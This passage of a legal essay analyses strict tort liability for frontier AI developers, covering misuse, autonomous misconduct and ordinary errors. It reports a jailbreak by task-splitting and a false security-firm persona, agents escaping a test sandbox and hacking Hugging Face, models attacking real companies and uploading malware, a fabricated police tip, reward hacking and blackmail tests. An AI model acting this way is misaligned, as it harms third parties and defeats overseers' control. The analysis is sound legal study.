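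Courts are cautious about such cases even when the plaintiff alleges negligence. Under a comment to section 19 of the Third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, judges may first decide, as a matter of policy, whether a seller owes any duty to guard against its customers' misconduct. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check that customers have valid driving licences.

### Gun sales and the user's own act

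A developer's best defense comes earlier, when the judge decides whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. The developer would argue that its model hurt nobody until a criminal used it. Gun makers have won with this argument, notably in the Oregon Supreme Court case *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985).

During a jail break in July 1982, an inmate shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22 calibre pistol small enough to pass as decoration on a belt buckle. A federal court dismissed his negligence and defective product claims. He then argued that designing and selling such guns was abnormally dangerous, and the federal court asked Oregon's judges whether that was so under state law.

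The Oregon Supreme Court held that strict liability did not cover making or marketing the gun. Strict liability rests on "the danger inherent in the activity itself", and Burkett had not claimed that either activity was dangerous apart from what people later did with the gun. The court accepted that using such a gun might arguably qualify. It also quoted a federal judge's view that the Second Restatement's rule is for activities that can directly harm people "in the vicinity", such as storing dynamite in a city.

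Comment g to section 20 takes the same position on gun sales. Under section 20, a risk counts only if it remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A person taking reasonable care does not shoot a stranger, so if "everyone" includes criminals, the risk of gun crime does not count.

The same reasoning would remove both the epidemic and the hospital attack. This is a problem for the dangerous-capability description, because its central case is deliberate misuse. For that reason, misuse would clearly fall within the risk if a court accepted the classification. But a court that assumes careful users may never accept it, because too little risk may remain without the misuse.

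In *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)*, written in 2001, Geistfeld attacks the assumption that everyone is careful, which was already in a draft of the Third Restatement. American criminals used guns in more than a million murders, assaults, robberies and rapes in 1993, and the assumption leaves out all such crimes. It also conflicts with negligence law, which treats crime as foreseeable. A shop that sells a pistol to an escaped convict in breach of the registration laws can be liable for the people he shoots.

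Geistfeld proposes a more realistic reading of "reasonable care" in the Second Restatement's third factor. A court would ask how much risk remains when people take only the care that the threat of negligence suits actually produces. That threat doesn't influence criminals who expect to escape, so their crimes would count toward the remaining risk.

One objection is that the makers of dynamite would then have to pay whenever a contractor's blast damaged a house. Geistfeld answers that the homeowner can normally recover from the contractor, who is already strictly liable, so suing the manufacturer too would gain nothing. A gunman, however, usually can't be found or can't pay. This part of his argument applies at least as well to AI, since a family is unlikely to collect damages from a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service.

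Even so, Geistfeld concludes that gun makers should probably not be strictly liable. Someone who reasonably shoots in self-defense and accidentally hits a bystander does not have to pay damages, and he infers that tort law puts self-defense ahead of the bystander's safety. Strict liability would raise the price of guns for people who buy them for protection. He admits that his inference might prove wrong on closer examination.

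That reasoning applies only partly to AI. Security teams use models to find holes in their own systems before attackers do, so a developer could plausibly call hacking ability a means of defense. Nobody needs to design a pathogen to protect their home, although vaccine researchers may need some of the same knowledge. His reasoning would therefore leave the epidemic victims with a stronger claim than the stroke patient's family. Both claims would be stronger in a state that follows the Second Restatement, because section 20's wording leaves less room for his reading.

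How closely the gun cases apply also depends on how the developer supplies its model. Publishing the weights is much like selling a gun, because the developer has no further part in what happens. But when the gang uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer's own machines carry out the attack. A blasting contractor is strictly liable even if a customer told it where to blast, and the developer's position is somewhat similar. This comparison fits the hospital attack better than the epidemic, because in the epidemic the model gave advice and the man did the dangerous work by hand.

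A developer would answer that the contractor knows it is blasting, while the developer doesn't know what the gang is doing. Strict liability doesn't normally depend on such knowledge, but a judge might still decide that the gang is the one carrying on the activity. *Burkett* doesn't settle the question, because a gun maker doesn't fire the gun when a customer asks.

### Stolen explosives and stolen models

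Courts sometimes count deliberate crime as part of an activity's danger, as cases on stolen explosives show. In the Supreme Court of Alaska's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), four young men broke into an explosives storage site outside Anchorage, set a charge and fled. They were apparently trying to hide an earlier theft. About 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up, damaging buildings within two miles and sometimes further away. The site was on land the government had set aside for storing explosives, 3,820 feet from the nearest building not used for that purpose.

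The Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies strictly liable. They knew of at least six earlier break-ins, so the crime was not extraordinary. The court also reasoned, independently of the break-ins, that storing explosives creates a risk of an explosion at the storage site, which is what happened. It quoted an 1889 Illinois opinion that listed "the incendiary's torch" beside lightning among the things that make stored explosives intolerable near homes.

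Unlike the guns in *Burkett*, explosives can go off even when everyone is careful. The Alaska court could find storing them dangerous without considering the thieves, so it only had to decide whether the thieves' crime took the explosion outside that existing danger. A gun maker's activity has no such danger of its own. Someone suing an AI developer over misuse would therefore do better if the judge had already found the model dangerous for a reason that doesn't depend on criminals, such as its unpredictability. But that creates a different problem, because harm from misuse doesn't fit well within the risk of unpredictability.

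An owner has a stronger defense against liability if thieves take the dangerous thing away before using it. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc.* (1981), decided by the Supreme Court of Indiana, someone stole about forty sticks of dynamite from a plant in Kentucky. Nearly three weeks later, an explosion at a house roughly 100 miles away in Indiana killed a twelve-year-old boy and injured his father and brother. A chemist found that residue from the house matched the plant's explosives.

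The father sued the company for negligent storage. The court assumed that the company had been careless but still ruled for it, because the theft, the journey and the deliberate bombing together relieved the company of responsibility. The court contrasted this with the Alaska case, where the blast had damaged the area around the storage site at the time of the break-in. It also refused to treat all storage of dynamite as abnormally dangerous, preferring to weigh the Second Restatement's factors case by case. Justice DeBruler dissented, comparing the theft to the illegal sale of alcohol to someone who then drives. Indiana already let juries consider liability for such sales, and he thought stolen dynamite was even more likely to endanger others.

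If spies copied a model's weights and used them months later to attack a hospital in another state, the facts would look more like those in *Bridges*. But stored weights don't endanger people nearby in the way that dynamite does, by possibly exploding where it is stored. If a judge had classified storing frontier models as abnormally dangerous because thieves might use them elsewhere, an attack in another state would be the kind of harm that justified the classification. *Bridges* would then be a poor guide, especially as it was a negligence case and the court expressly limited its decision to the facts.

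Some courts treat the crime itself as a reason to deny liability. WLF's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1997) reports that, in a suit over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the court held that the bomber's crime broke the causal chain between the sale of fertilizer and the deaths. WLF, a legal group, had filed a brief supporting that conclusion. Whether a crime breaks the causal chain is a separate question from whether misuse is part of the risk that justifies strict liability. But if the possibility of such crimes was the reason for strict liability, it would make little sense to excuse the developer because one occurred.

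### How much the models help

A court willing to count criminal misuse would still need evidence that the risk is highly significant. Developers' own documents provide some evidence for biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its tests of Claude Opus 4, called a system card. It describes a trial in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

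OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The two statements, like the developers' safety frameworks, do not amount to an admission that a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care.

A good written plan may not help much in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results,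 the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

This is the more relevant of the two experiments, because a plan harms nobody until someone carries it out. A developer could fairly cite it to argue that the models of mid-2025 added little to what beginners could already do. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, or about people who already have laboratory training and need help with only one difficult step.

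The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because it includes a real campaign. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into the systems of about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes reporting login details that did not work.

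The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm and splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless. Their success helps a plaintiff who must show that the risk remains even when developers take care. It also shows that people can misuse a model on a large scale. But the campaign's purpose was espionage, and Anthropic reported no injuries, so it does not show that such misuse will cause physical harm.

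The models have improved since. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic rated models above "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. A hospital that runs on that software is exposed if it has not yet installed the patches and an attacker has the same model. A judge could reasonably find a highly significant risk in that case, but the published evidence on biology still leaves more room for doubt.

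### Proving that the model made the difference

Even when a harm is at the centre of the risk, the plaintiff must show factual cause to be compensated. Suppose 1,000 people attempt similar attacks, and 1 percent would succeed without AI. If a model raises the chance to 3 percent, thirty succeed instead of ten, so two thirds of the successes are attributable to the model. A victim who knows only that the attacker used the model can say that it probably made the difference, which satisfies the usual standard of more likely than not.

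If the model raises the chance of success from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, fifteen of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed, and five of those, or one third, are attributable to the model. On these numbers alone, no victim can show that the model was more likely than not the cause, so every victim loses in court, including the victims of those five attacks. A victim with no other evidence can win only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

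The two experiments fall on opposite sides of that line. The scores in Anthropic's trial are not chances of success, but if they were, the rise from 25 to 63 percent would make 60 percent of successes attributable to the model. The laboratory study estimated that success was 1.4 times as likely with the model, which would make 29 percent of successes attributable to it. The plausible range for that estimate extends from a model that lowers the chance of success to one responsible for 62 percent of successes.

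A small increase in risk can still be a grave danger. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, raising the chance of success from 1 percent to 1.5 percent adds 500 expected deaths for each attempt. A judge might find that risk highly significant and impose strict liability, but no victim could meet the standard of proof for causation from those figures alone. Twerski and Sebok have proposed a solution for gun cases, which is to award damages in proportion to the chance that the defendant caused the loss. In this example, each victim would recover a third of the loss.

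The calculation also depends on what the attacker would have used instead. Geistfeld makes a similar argument about guns, that even if careless dealers supplied more than half of the guns criminals carry, most of those criminals would otherwise have paid a little more and bought a gun elsewhere. If a rival's freely available model would have given the attacker a 2.8 percent chance of success, and the defendant's model gave a 3 percent chance, the defendant's model accounts for only about 7 percent of the successes.

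Geistfeld thinks strict liability avoids this problem, because the claim depends on the use of the maker's gun and not on what a more careful maker would have done. His argument makes sense when the product did the damage. Nobody would excuse a blaster because the landowner could have hired a different one. But the argument doesn't help where the attacker might have succeeded with no model at all, as ten of the thirty would have.

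Evidence about the particular attacker can be more persuasive than averages. In an Arkansas case that Geistfeld discusses, a dealer sold a pistol to a convict who had no money and paid with a worthless cheque. The convict shot three people the next day, and a more careful dealer would almost certainly not have sold him a gun. A record of an attacker's conversation with a model could help a plaintiff in the same way if it showed that the attacker had been stuck for weeks and got past the difficulty only with the model's answer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have that record, but if the attacker downloaded published weights, the only copy may be on the attacker's computer.

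## When an AI system acts on its own

A misaligned action is conduct by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended or would approve, unlike misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and the model helps. In 2026, models from four developers broke into outside companies' computers during tests, and Anthropic's agents sent false information to government websites. No developer reported an injury, but some published detailed accounts of what their models did. A judge could use those accounts to decide what makes frontier AI dangerous.

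### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. Agents (models that carry out a series of actions by themselves) had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. They were meant to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped the test environment, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

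The main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took login credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July that the models had entered four accounts on four other services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

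The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the correct answer, but their written reasoning relied on the false assumption that the grading program would also check how they had found it. Some agents refused to take part, while others noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued. OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and called the incident a "warning shot".

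### Break-ins caused by a set-up error

Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three break-ins, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth on 9 September. In each exercise, the model had to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

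| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 outside systems had run it |
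| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after recognising that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had received false information about where they were. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it also blamed the models. It found "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness" in pursuing the task. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers strengthened the evidence that the environment was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

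Irregular, the outside firm involved in Anthropic's tests, also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke into real companies. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed another company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) also attributes those breaches to an apparent set-up error and reports that Gemini took no information.

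### Visa applications and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some less serious incidents. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but did not prohibit sending forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator.

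Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after practice websites failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). They submitted one in May and the rest in August. The department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

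Anthropic concluded that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

### Whether more care would have prevented the break-ins

These reports give a developer a good argument against strict liability, because they describe many mistakes that a more careful company could have avoided. OpenAI found that if its current monitoring system had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes that its four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Most judges in Boston's survey would probably have concluded that negligence law was enough.

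A negligence claim against OpenAI might well succeed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the May observation was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed.

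Other findings suggest that a serious risk would remain even with better precautions. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal that its models could behave this badly. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models always correctly described the environment as simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. But Anthropic also found that one of its new types of monitor would have missed the original incident.

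The OpenAI case is therefore better evidence for strict liability than the cases at the other three companies. Connecting a test to the internet by mistake is ordinary carelessness, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents offline and failed. But a judge would need evidence that such failures are likely to injure people, and so far they have mainly exposed data.

### Which events fall within the risk

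The break-ins have prompted new bills, but a court hearing a claim about them today would have to apply existing law. Data loss may not count as physical harm under section 20, so most of the actual victims probably couldn't rely on strict liability. To see what the three descriptions would cover, suppose two of the events had led to bodily injury. In the first, the package that Mythos 5 uploaded runs on a hospital's computers, the model uses the hospital's credentials to explore its network, and a patient dies when a system crashes. In the second, officers in Philadelphia believe the false tip and break an innocent man's arm while arresting him.

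Misaligned action is the central case if the danger of frontier AI is described as unpredictability. If a judge classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because developers can't reliably control it, the patient's death would be the kind of harm the judge had in mind. The OpenAI incident would fit that description equally well, since the company's agents were supposed to stay inside the test.

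The Anthropic cases are less simple because the models had instructions to attack something. Under Anthropic's July explanation, the models did what the company asked and a set-up error caused the harm. A human tester who received the same false assurance might have attacked the wrong company too. Under the September explanation, the harm falls within the risk because it came from the way the models handled evidence that their targets were real. Even in July, Anthropic thought a person would probably have realised that uploading the package was no longer part of an exercise.

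Coverage under this description may therefore depend on why a model acted, and the developer holds most of the evidence about that. A victim would need the transcripts and might need experts to rerun parts of the incident. Opus 4.7 would be the most disputed case. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. Human security testers could misunderstand the limits of an assignment in the same way.

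A break-in also falls within the dangerous-capability description if the judge counted hacking among the dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's agents used such a capability, since they found several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's models relied on basic techniques, so Anthropic could argue that a free hacking tool would have done the same damage. But a person has to direct such a tool, whereas Anthropic's models worked by themselves for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, trying one approach after another. This is close to the unaided attack that Ramakrishnan accepts may be abnormally dangerous.

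The visa applications and the police tip probably fall outside the dangerous-capability description, because anyone with a web browser can fill in a form. Similarly, the blasting at Preston Mill frightened the mink, but its noise was not what made dynamite dangerous. The model that sent the tip may also be able to write malicious software, but that ability had nothing to do with the broken arm. Without strict liability, the arrested man would have to prove negligence, and he could point out that Anthropic let a model act on random web pages without barring it from filling in forms.

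His strict liability claim would be stronger under the unpredictability description. An ordinary form-filling program might have sent the police meaningless text, but it would not have invented a plausible witness. The claim would still be uncertain if the judge had been thinking only of models that interfere with machinery or essential computer systems.

Most of the events don't fit the catastrophic-scale description. None came close to SB 53's threshold, and a visa form could hardly have led to a disaster of that size. Gemini entered three companies' systems and Opus 4.7 attacked one company, but in either case the harm had no obvious way to spread much further.

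The malicious package is the most plausible exception. Programmers around the world install software from PyPI, so a harmful package can spread to many organisations at once. If one patient had died because of it, the family could argue that only PyPI's quick response had kept the damage small. They would still need evidence that this package could have disabled many hospitals, rather than just copying credentials from the machines that ran it.

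### The keeper of a wild animal

The closest legal parallel is the rule for wild animals in section 507 of the Second Restatement. A keeper is strictly liable only for harm from a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of the animal's class, or that the keeper knows or has reason to know about. The keeper of a bear is therefore strictly liable when it mauls someone, but not when a motorist hits it while it is sleeping on the road.

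No court could apply section 507 directly to software, but the rule fits AI agents better than the rules for explosives do. Unlike dynamite, an animal pursues goals and responds to obstacles, and its keeper may know its general habits without being able to predict what it will do next. Section 507 also gives a judge a way to describe AI's unpredictability more specifically. The judge would have to identify the harmful things that such systems tend to do, rather than find AI dangerous because it might do anything.

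The first difficulty is choosing which class to put an AI system in. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus*, an English case from 1957, a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus strictly liable because the law treats elephants as a dangerous class. Under that reasoning, a developer could not escape liability by showing that its own model had behaved well in tests.

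A developer can change a model's behaviour within months, whereas elephants inherit their habits and keep them. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased over successive Claude models, although Mythos 5 did unusually badly. A judge who put all language models in one class would find that they mostly answer questions and rarely break into anything. "Agents that pursue difficult tasks with access to computers" would be a more useful class, because the break-ins happened under those conditions.

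Within that class, going beyond permitted limits to finish a task looks like a characteristic propensity. OpenAI attributes its incident partly to reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It gives the example of a much older game-playing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. The ExploitGym results also show that the propensity tends to appear on tasks the models have not been able to solve. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages about the attack.

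The visa applications follow a similar pattern, because the agents turned to the real website after the practice sites failed. But section 507 requires a dangerous propensity, and persistence is much less dangerous in an agent filling in forms than in one trying to break into computers. The police tip doesn't fit the pattern, since nothing had blocked the model's task.

Models from four developers have now broken into outside systems, but this does not settle whether such break-ins are a characteristic risk. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google all involved Irregular and similar set-up errors, so they are not independent evidence. All the break-ins also happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to attack anything.

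### What tests can show about a model's propensities

Developers had published relevant tests before 2026. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let a company executive die when the executive planned to replace them and had aims that conflicted with theirs (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived", and a defendant would quote that description. The experiment shows that many models could choose a lethal action under extreme pressure, but not how often they would do so in a real company.

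Good test results are also hard to interpret. Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward got perfect scores in Anthropic's blackmail tests, where earlier models had blackmailed people, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Anthropic warned, in a document published with Haiku 4.5 and quoted by Willison, that the model often remarked that it was being tested, so its behaviour might not represent what it would do in a real situation. Haiku 4.5 later sent the false tip to the police. Blackmail and false tips are different behaviours, so the earlier scores may still have been right, but they didn't show that the model was generally safe.

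Reruns of real incidents are probably the best evidence available. Anthropic restarted its internal research model at various points in the model's attack, and in most of these reruns the model kept attacking, so it may have been luck that it stopped in the original incident. A court could use such results much like testimony about how often a breed of animal attacks when cornered. But the developer usually has to run these experiments or let someone else do so. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

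A plaintiff who can't show that a propensity is characteristic can still rely on what the developer knew. Courts usually attribute what employees learn in their work to their employer, so OpenAI arguably knew from late May that its agents were evading restrictions. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its published documents. Under section 507, such knowledge extends strict liability to propensities that are not typical of the class. The trial judge's rule in *Foster* would have worked similarly for blasting, but it was incompatible with the Washington Supreme Court's reasoning.

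This part of the rule could discourage developers from studying their models closely. The words "reason to know" reduce the problem, since a developer can't escape liability by ignoring obvious signs. Government pressure may also help. According to Cross, the White House's AI task force told companies after the visa incident to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. Such disclosures would also warn other developers about what their own models might do.

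### The system's own decision as a cause

A developer might argue that the AI system's own decision broke the causal chain, as the mothers' killing of their kittens did in *Madsen*. OpenAI's transcripts provide some support for this, because some agents considered whether attacking Hugging Face was allowed and then went ahead, while others refused. On this view, the decision to go ahead was the agents' rather than OpenAI's.

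The analogy with the mink is weak because the mink belonged to the plaintiff. The blaster had not bred them or made them nervous, and the Utah court thought nobody would expect an explosion to make them kill their young. OpenAI trained its agents, gave them the task and ran them on its own machines. The agents are more like the keeper's bear. A bear may also hesitate before it attacks, but the keeper is still liable, because the risk of attack is the reason for strict liability.

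The law sometimes excuses a defendant when another person deliberately causes the harm, as the Indiana court did after the theft of the dynamite. The bomber is then legally responsible, and the victims can at least try to sue him. An AI system has no money and nobody can sue it, so treating its decision as an independent cause would leave the victims with no one to claim from, even when the developer's own experiment had injured them.

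The argument also leads to odd results when several agents work together. One OpenAI agent stopped because Hugging Face was not part of its task, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. If an agent's decision could break the causal chain, that message might excuse OpenAI, even though both agents belonged to the company and were part of its test.

Human mistakes are more plausible as intervening causes. Meta could blame Irregular's configuration error, and OpenAI could blame the Hugging Face users who left their credentials exposed on the internet. But under section 522 of the Second Restatement, a defendant remains strictly liable despite another person's negligence. Washington's narrower rule in the fireworks case would probably lead to the same result, because failing to isolate a dangerous model is one of the most obvious ways a test can go wrong.

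A developer would do better to argue about the scope of liability than about causation. If a judge had classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous solely because terrorists might use it to make weapons, an AI agent that broke into a hospital by itself would have caused a different kind of harm from the one the judge relied on. The developer could escape strict liability under the harm-within-the-risk limit without claiming that its own system acted independently of the developer.

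### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

A developer could also rely on section 20's requirement that the risk be foreseeable. Nobody at Anthropic foresaw that a model practising on web pages would claim to have seen a murder suspect. The developer would argue that if nobody could have foreseen this, it can't be part of a foreseeable risk. If somebody could have foreseen it, a careful developer would have prevented it, so negligence law is enough. On this argument, strict liability for unpredictable behaviour would cover nothing.

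The second half of this argument is wrong because people can't always prevent what they foresee. Blasters know that rocks may fly and take precautions, but some rocks fly anyway. OpenAI likewise knew that agents might try to cheat, and its precautions still failed.

The first half depends on how precisely someone must foresee the behaviour. For AI, as for Weil's pet tiger, it should be enough that people foresaw the general kind of behaviour, and there is good evidence that they did. In 2025, SB 53 listed cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developers' control. Anthropic wrote in September that its incidents did not represent "categorically new failure modes", which would help a plaintiff show that the danger was already known.

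But the description of the danger can't be too general. Everyone foresees that an AI system will sometimes do something unintended, and if that were enough, the limit would exclude almost nothing. A judge could define the foreseen danger as a system doing things its developer and user don't allow in order to finish a task. This covers OpenAI's incident and most of Anthropic's break-ins, but not a wrong diagnosis by a system that is doing what the doctor asked. It's unclear whether it covers the police tip, because the instructions didn't prohibit using forms, although nobody would have approved of lying to the police.

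Some parts of the Hugging Face incident probably surprised everyone at OpenAI. Agents on separate tasks divided up the work, shared credentials and sometimes stopped pursuing their own assignments. But if their attack had injured someone, this surprise should not have excused OpenAI. A break-in was the kind of harm that people feared, even though the agents organised it in a new way.

The developer's argument succeeds when the kind of harm is new as well. Suppose a model's text happened to contain a word pattern that caused seizures in some readers, and no scientist had known text could do this. Weil would probably want the developer to pay, since he objects to making victims prove that a specific danger was foreseeable. But seizures from reading have little to do with an agent exceeding its permissions, so a court applying section 29 would probably not impose strict liability.

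When the activity began also matters if courts adopt the view Gillam cites that strict liability depends on what the defendant could foresee at that time. Before July 2026, a developer could argue that no test was known to have led to a serious break-in at another company, but a developer starting a similar test now can't.

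## Ordinary errors

An ordinary error is a mistake of a familiar kind that an AI system makes while trying to do what its user asked. Nobody intends any harm, and the system doesn't exceed its task as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The first three of these cases are ordinary errors, but the fourth is harder to classify:

- A doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a model, which suggests a common illness that fits most of them. The doctor agrees, and the patient dies of a rarer disease.
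- A mother asks how much of a medicine her son can take. The model gives ten times the safe dose and cites a guideline that doesn't exist, and the boy ends up in intensive care.
- A model writes code for a factory crane. A mistake in the code makes the crane stop abruptly, and its swinging load breaks a worker's arm.
- A lonely man talks to a chatbot for months. It starts to encourage his thoughts of suicide, and he takes his own life.

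All four cases involve physical harm, which section 20 requires. If the crane had stopped without hurting anyone or damaging anything, the factory would have lost only production time, and section 20 would not have applied.

### Why most errors fall outside the risk

The diagnosis, dose and crane cases resemble the case of the explosives truck that hits a pedestrian. In each, the model helped cause an injury of a kind that people also suffer without frontier AI. Doctors overlook rare diseases, nurses misplace decimal points, and programmers write faulty code.

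The dangerous-capability description clearly excludes these errors, because it concerns what a model does well. A model that can design a pathogen may also misread a rash, but its skill with pathogens didn't cause the misreading. The catastrophic-scale description also excludes them, unless the same mistake could have injured a great many people.

Weil largely accepts this result. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Liability for AI Harms*, he distinguishes alignment failures, in which the system pursues a goal or uses a method that its user would reject, from capability failures, in which it isn't good enough at the task. He would not make developers strictly liable for a car crash or a bad medical outcome if a human driver or doctor would not be liable. A stricter rule for AI could slow the spread of tools that prevent more injuries than they cause. He expects the standard to rise once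 AI has taken over such work entirely, because comparing it with human performance would then make little sense.

### What it would cost to cover them

Ramakrishnan uses medical diagnosis to show what might happen if strict liability did cover errors. If a developer had to pay whenever a plausible but wrong suggestion led to a death, it would have good reason not to offer diagnostic help at all.

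Suppose the doctors in a group of hospitals would miss 100 fatal illnesses a year by themselves. With a model's help they catch 60 of those, but the model also misleads them into missing 20 illnesses they would have caught. Deaths fall from 100 to 60. A strictly liable developer would owe damages for the 20 deaths and get no credit for the 60 it prevented. At $5 million a death, it would have to earn $100 million a year from the tool to cover the damages. Hospitals might pay that much for such a good tool, so the argument is stronger for a free chatbot, whose developer can't charge for most of the good it does.

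In his other example, a university takes a copy of a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would make the original developer pay for carelessness it had no reason to expect. He compares the developer to a company that makes sound parts. Courts have been reluctant to hold such companies strictly liable when another manufacturer builds the parts into a defective product, partly because nobody can insure against every possible use.

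Weil told Filan that, when several companies contribute to a system, a court should identify which of them did something abnormally dangerous and judge the others under negligence law. The developer here would still face strict liability under that approach, because Weil considers training the frontier model the abnormally dangerous step. Under section 522, another person's negligence, such as the university's, is no excuse. The developer avoids strict liability only because a misdiagnosis is not the kind of harm that makes frontier AI abnormally dangerous. If the retraining had removed the model's safeguards and someone had then used it to make a pathogen, the developer would not have this defense.

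Ramakrishnan uses these examples to argue against strict liability, but they are weak arguments against a version with the harm-within-the-risk limit, as long as courts can tell errors from the harms that strict liability covers.

### Why the invented dose is harder to exclude

Weil would leave capability failures to negligence law, but it is difficult to separate them from the harms strict liability would cover if the risk is described as unpredictability. In 2024, he justified strict liability partly on the ground that "no one knows how to build highly reliable frontier AI systems". That reason also applies to capability failures, because an unreliable system may invent a drug dose as well as break into a computer.

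The two kinds of failure may also have a common origin. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2026 report in which METR warns that training can reward models for exploiting flaws in automated grading. When people or other models do the grading, training can reward flattery and misleading evidence of good performance. A model that has learned to produce answers that look right might invent a dose when it doesn't know the right one and fake a test result when it can't finish a program.

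In the Philadelphia case, the model invented the sighting in the false police tip, much as the model in the second case invented a guideline. If a judge decides that the tip falls within the risk because nobody can reliably stop models from making things up, the boy's overdose seems to fall within it too. Most other errors would as well, and the limit would exclude very little.

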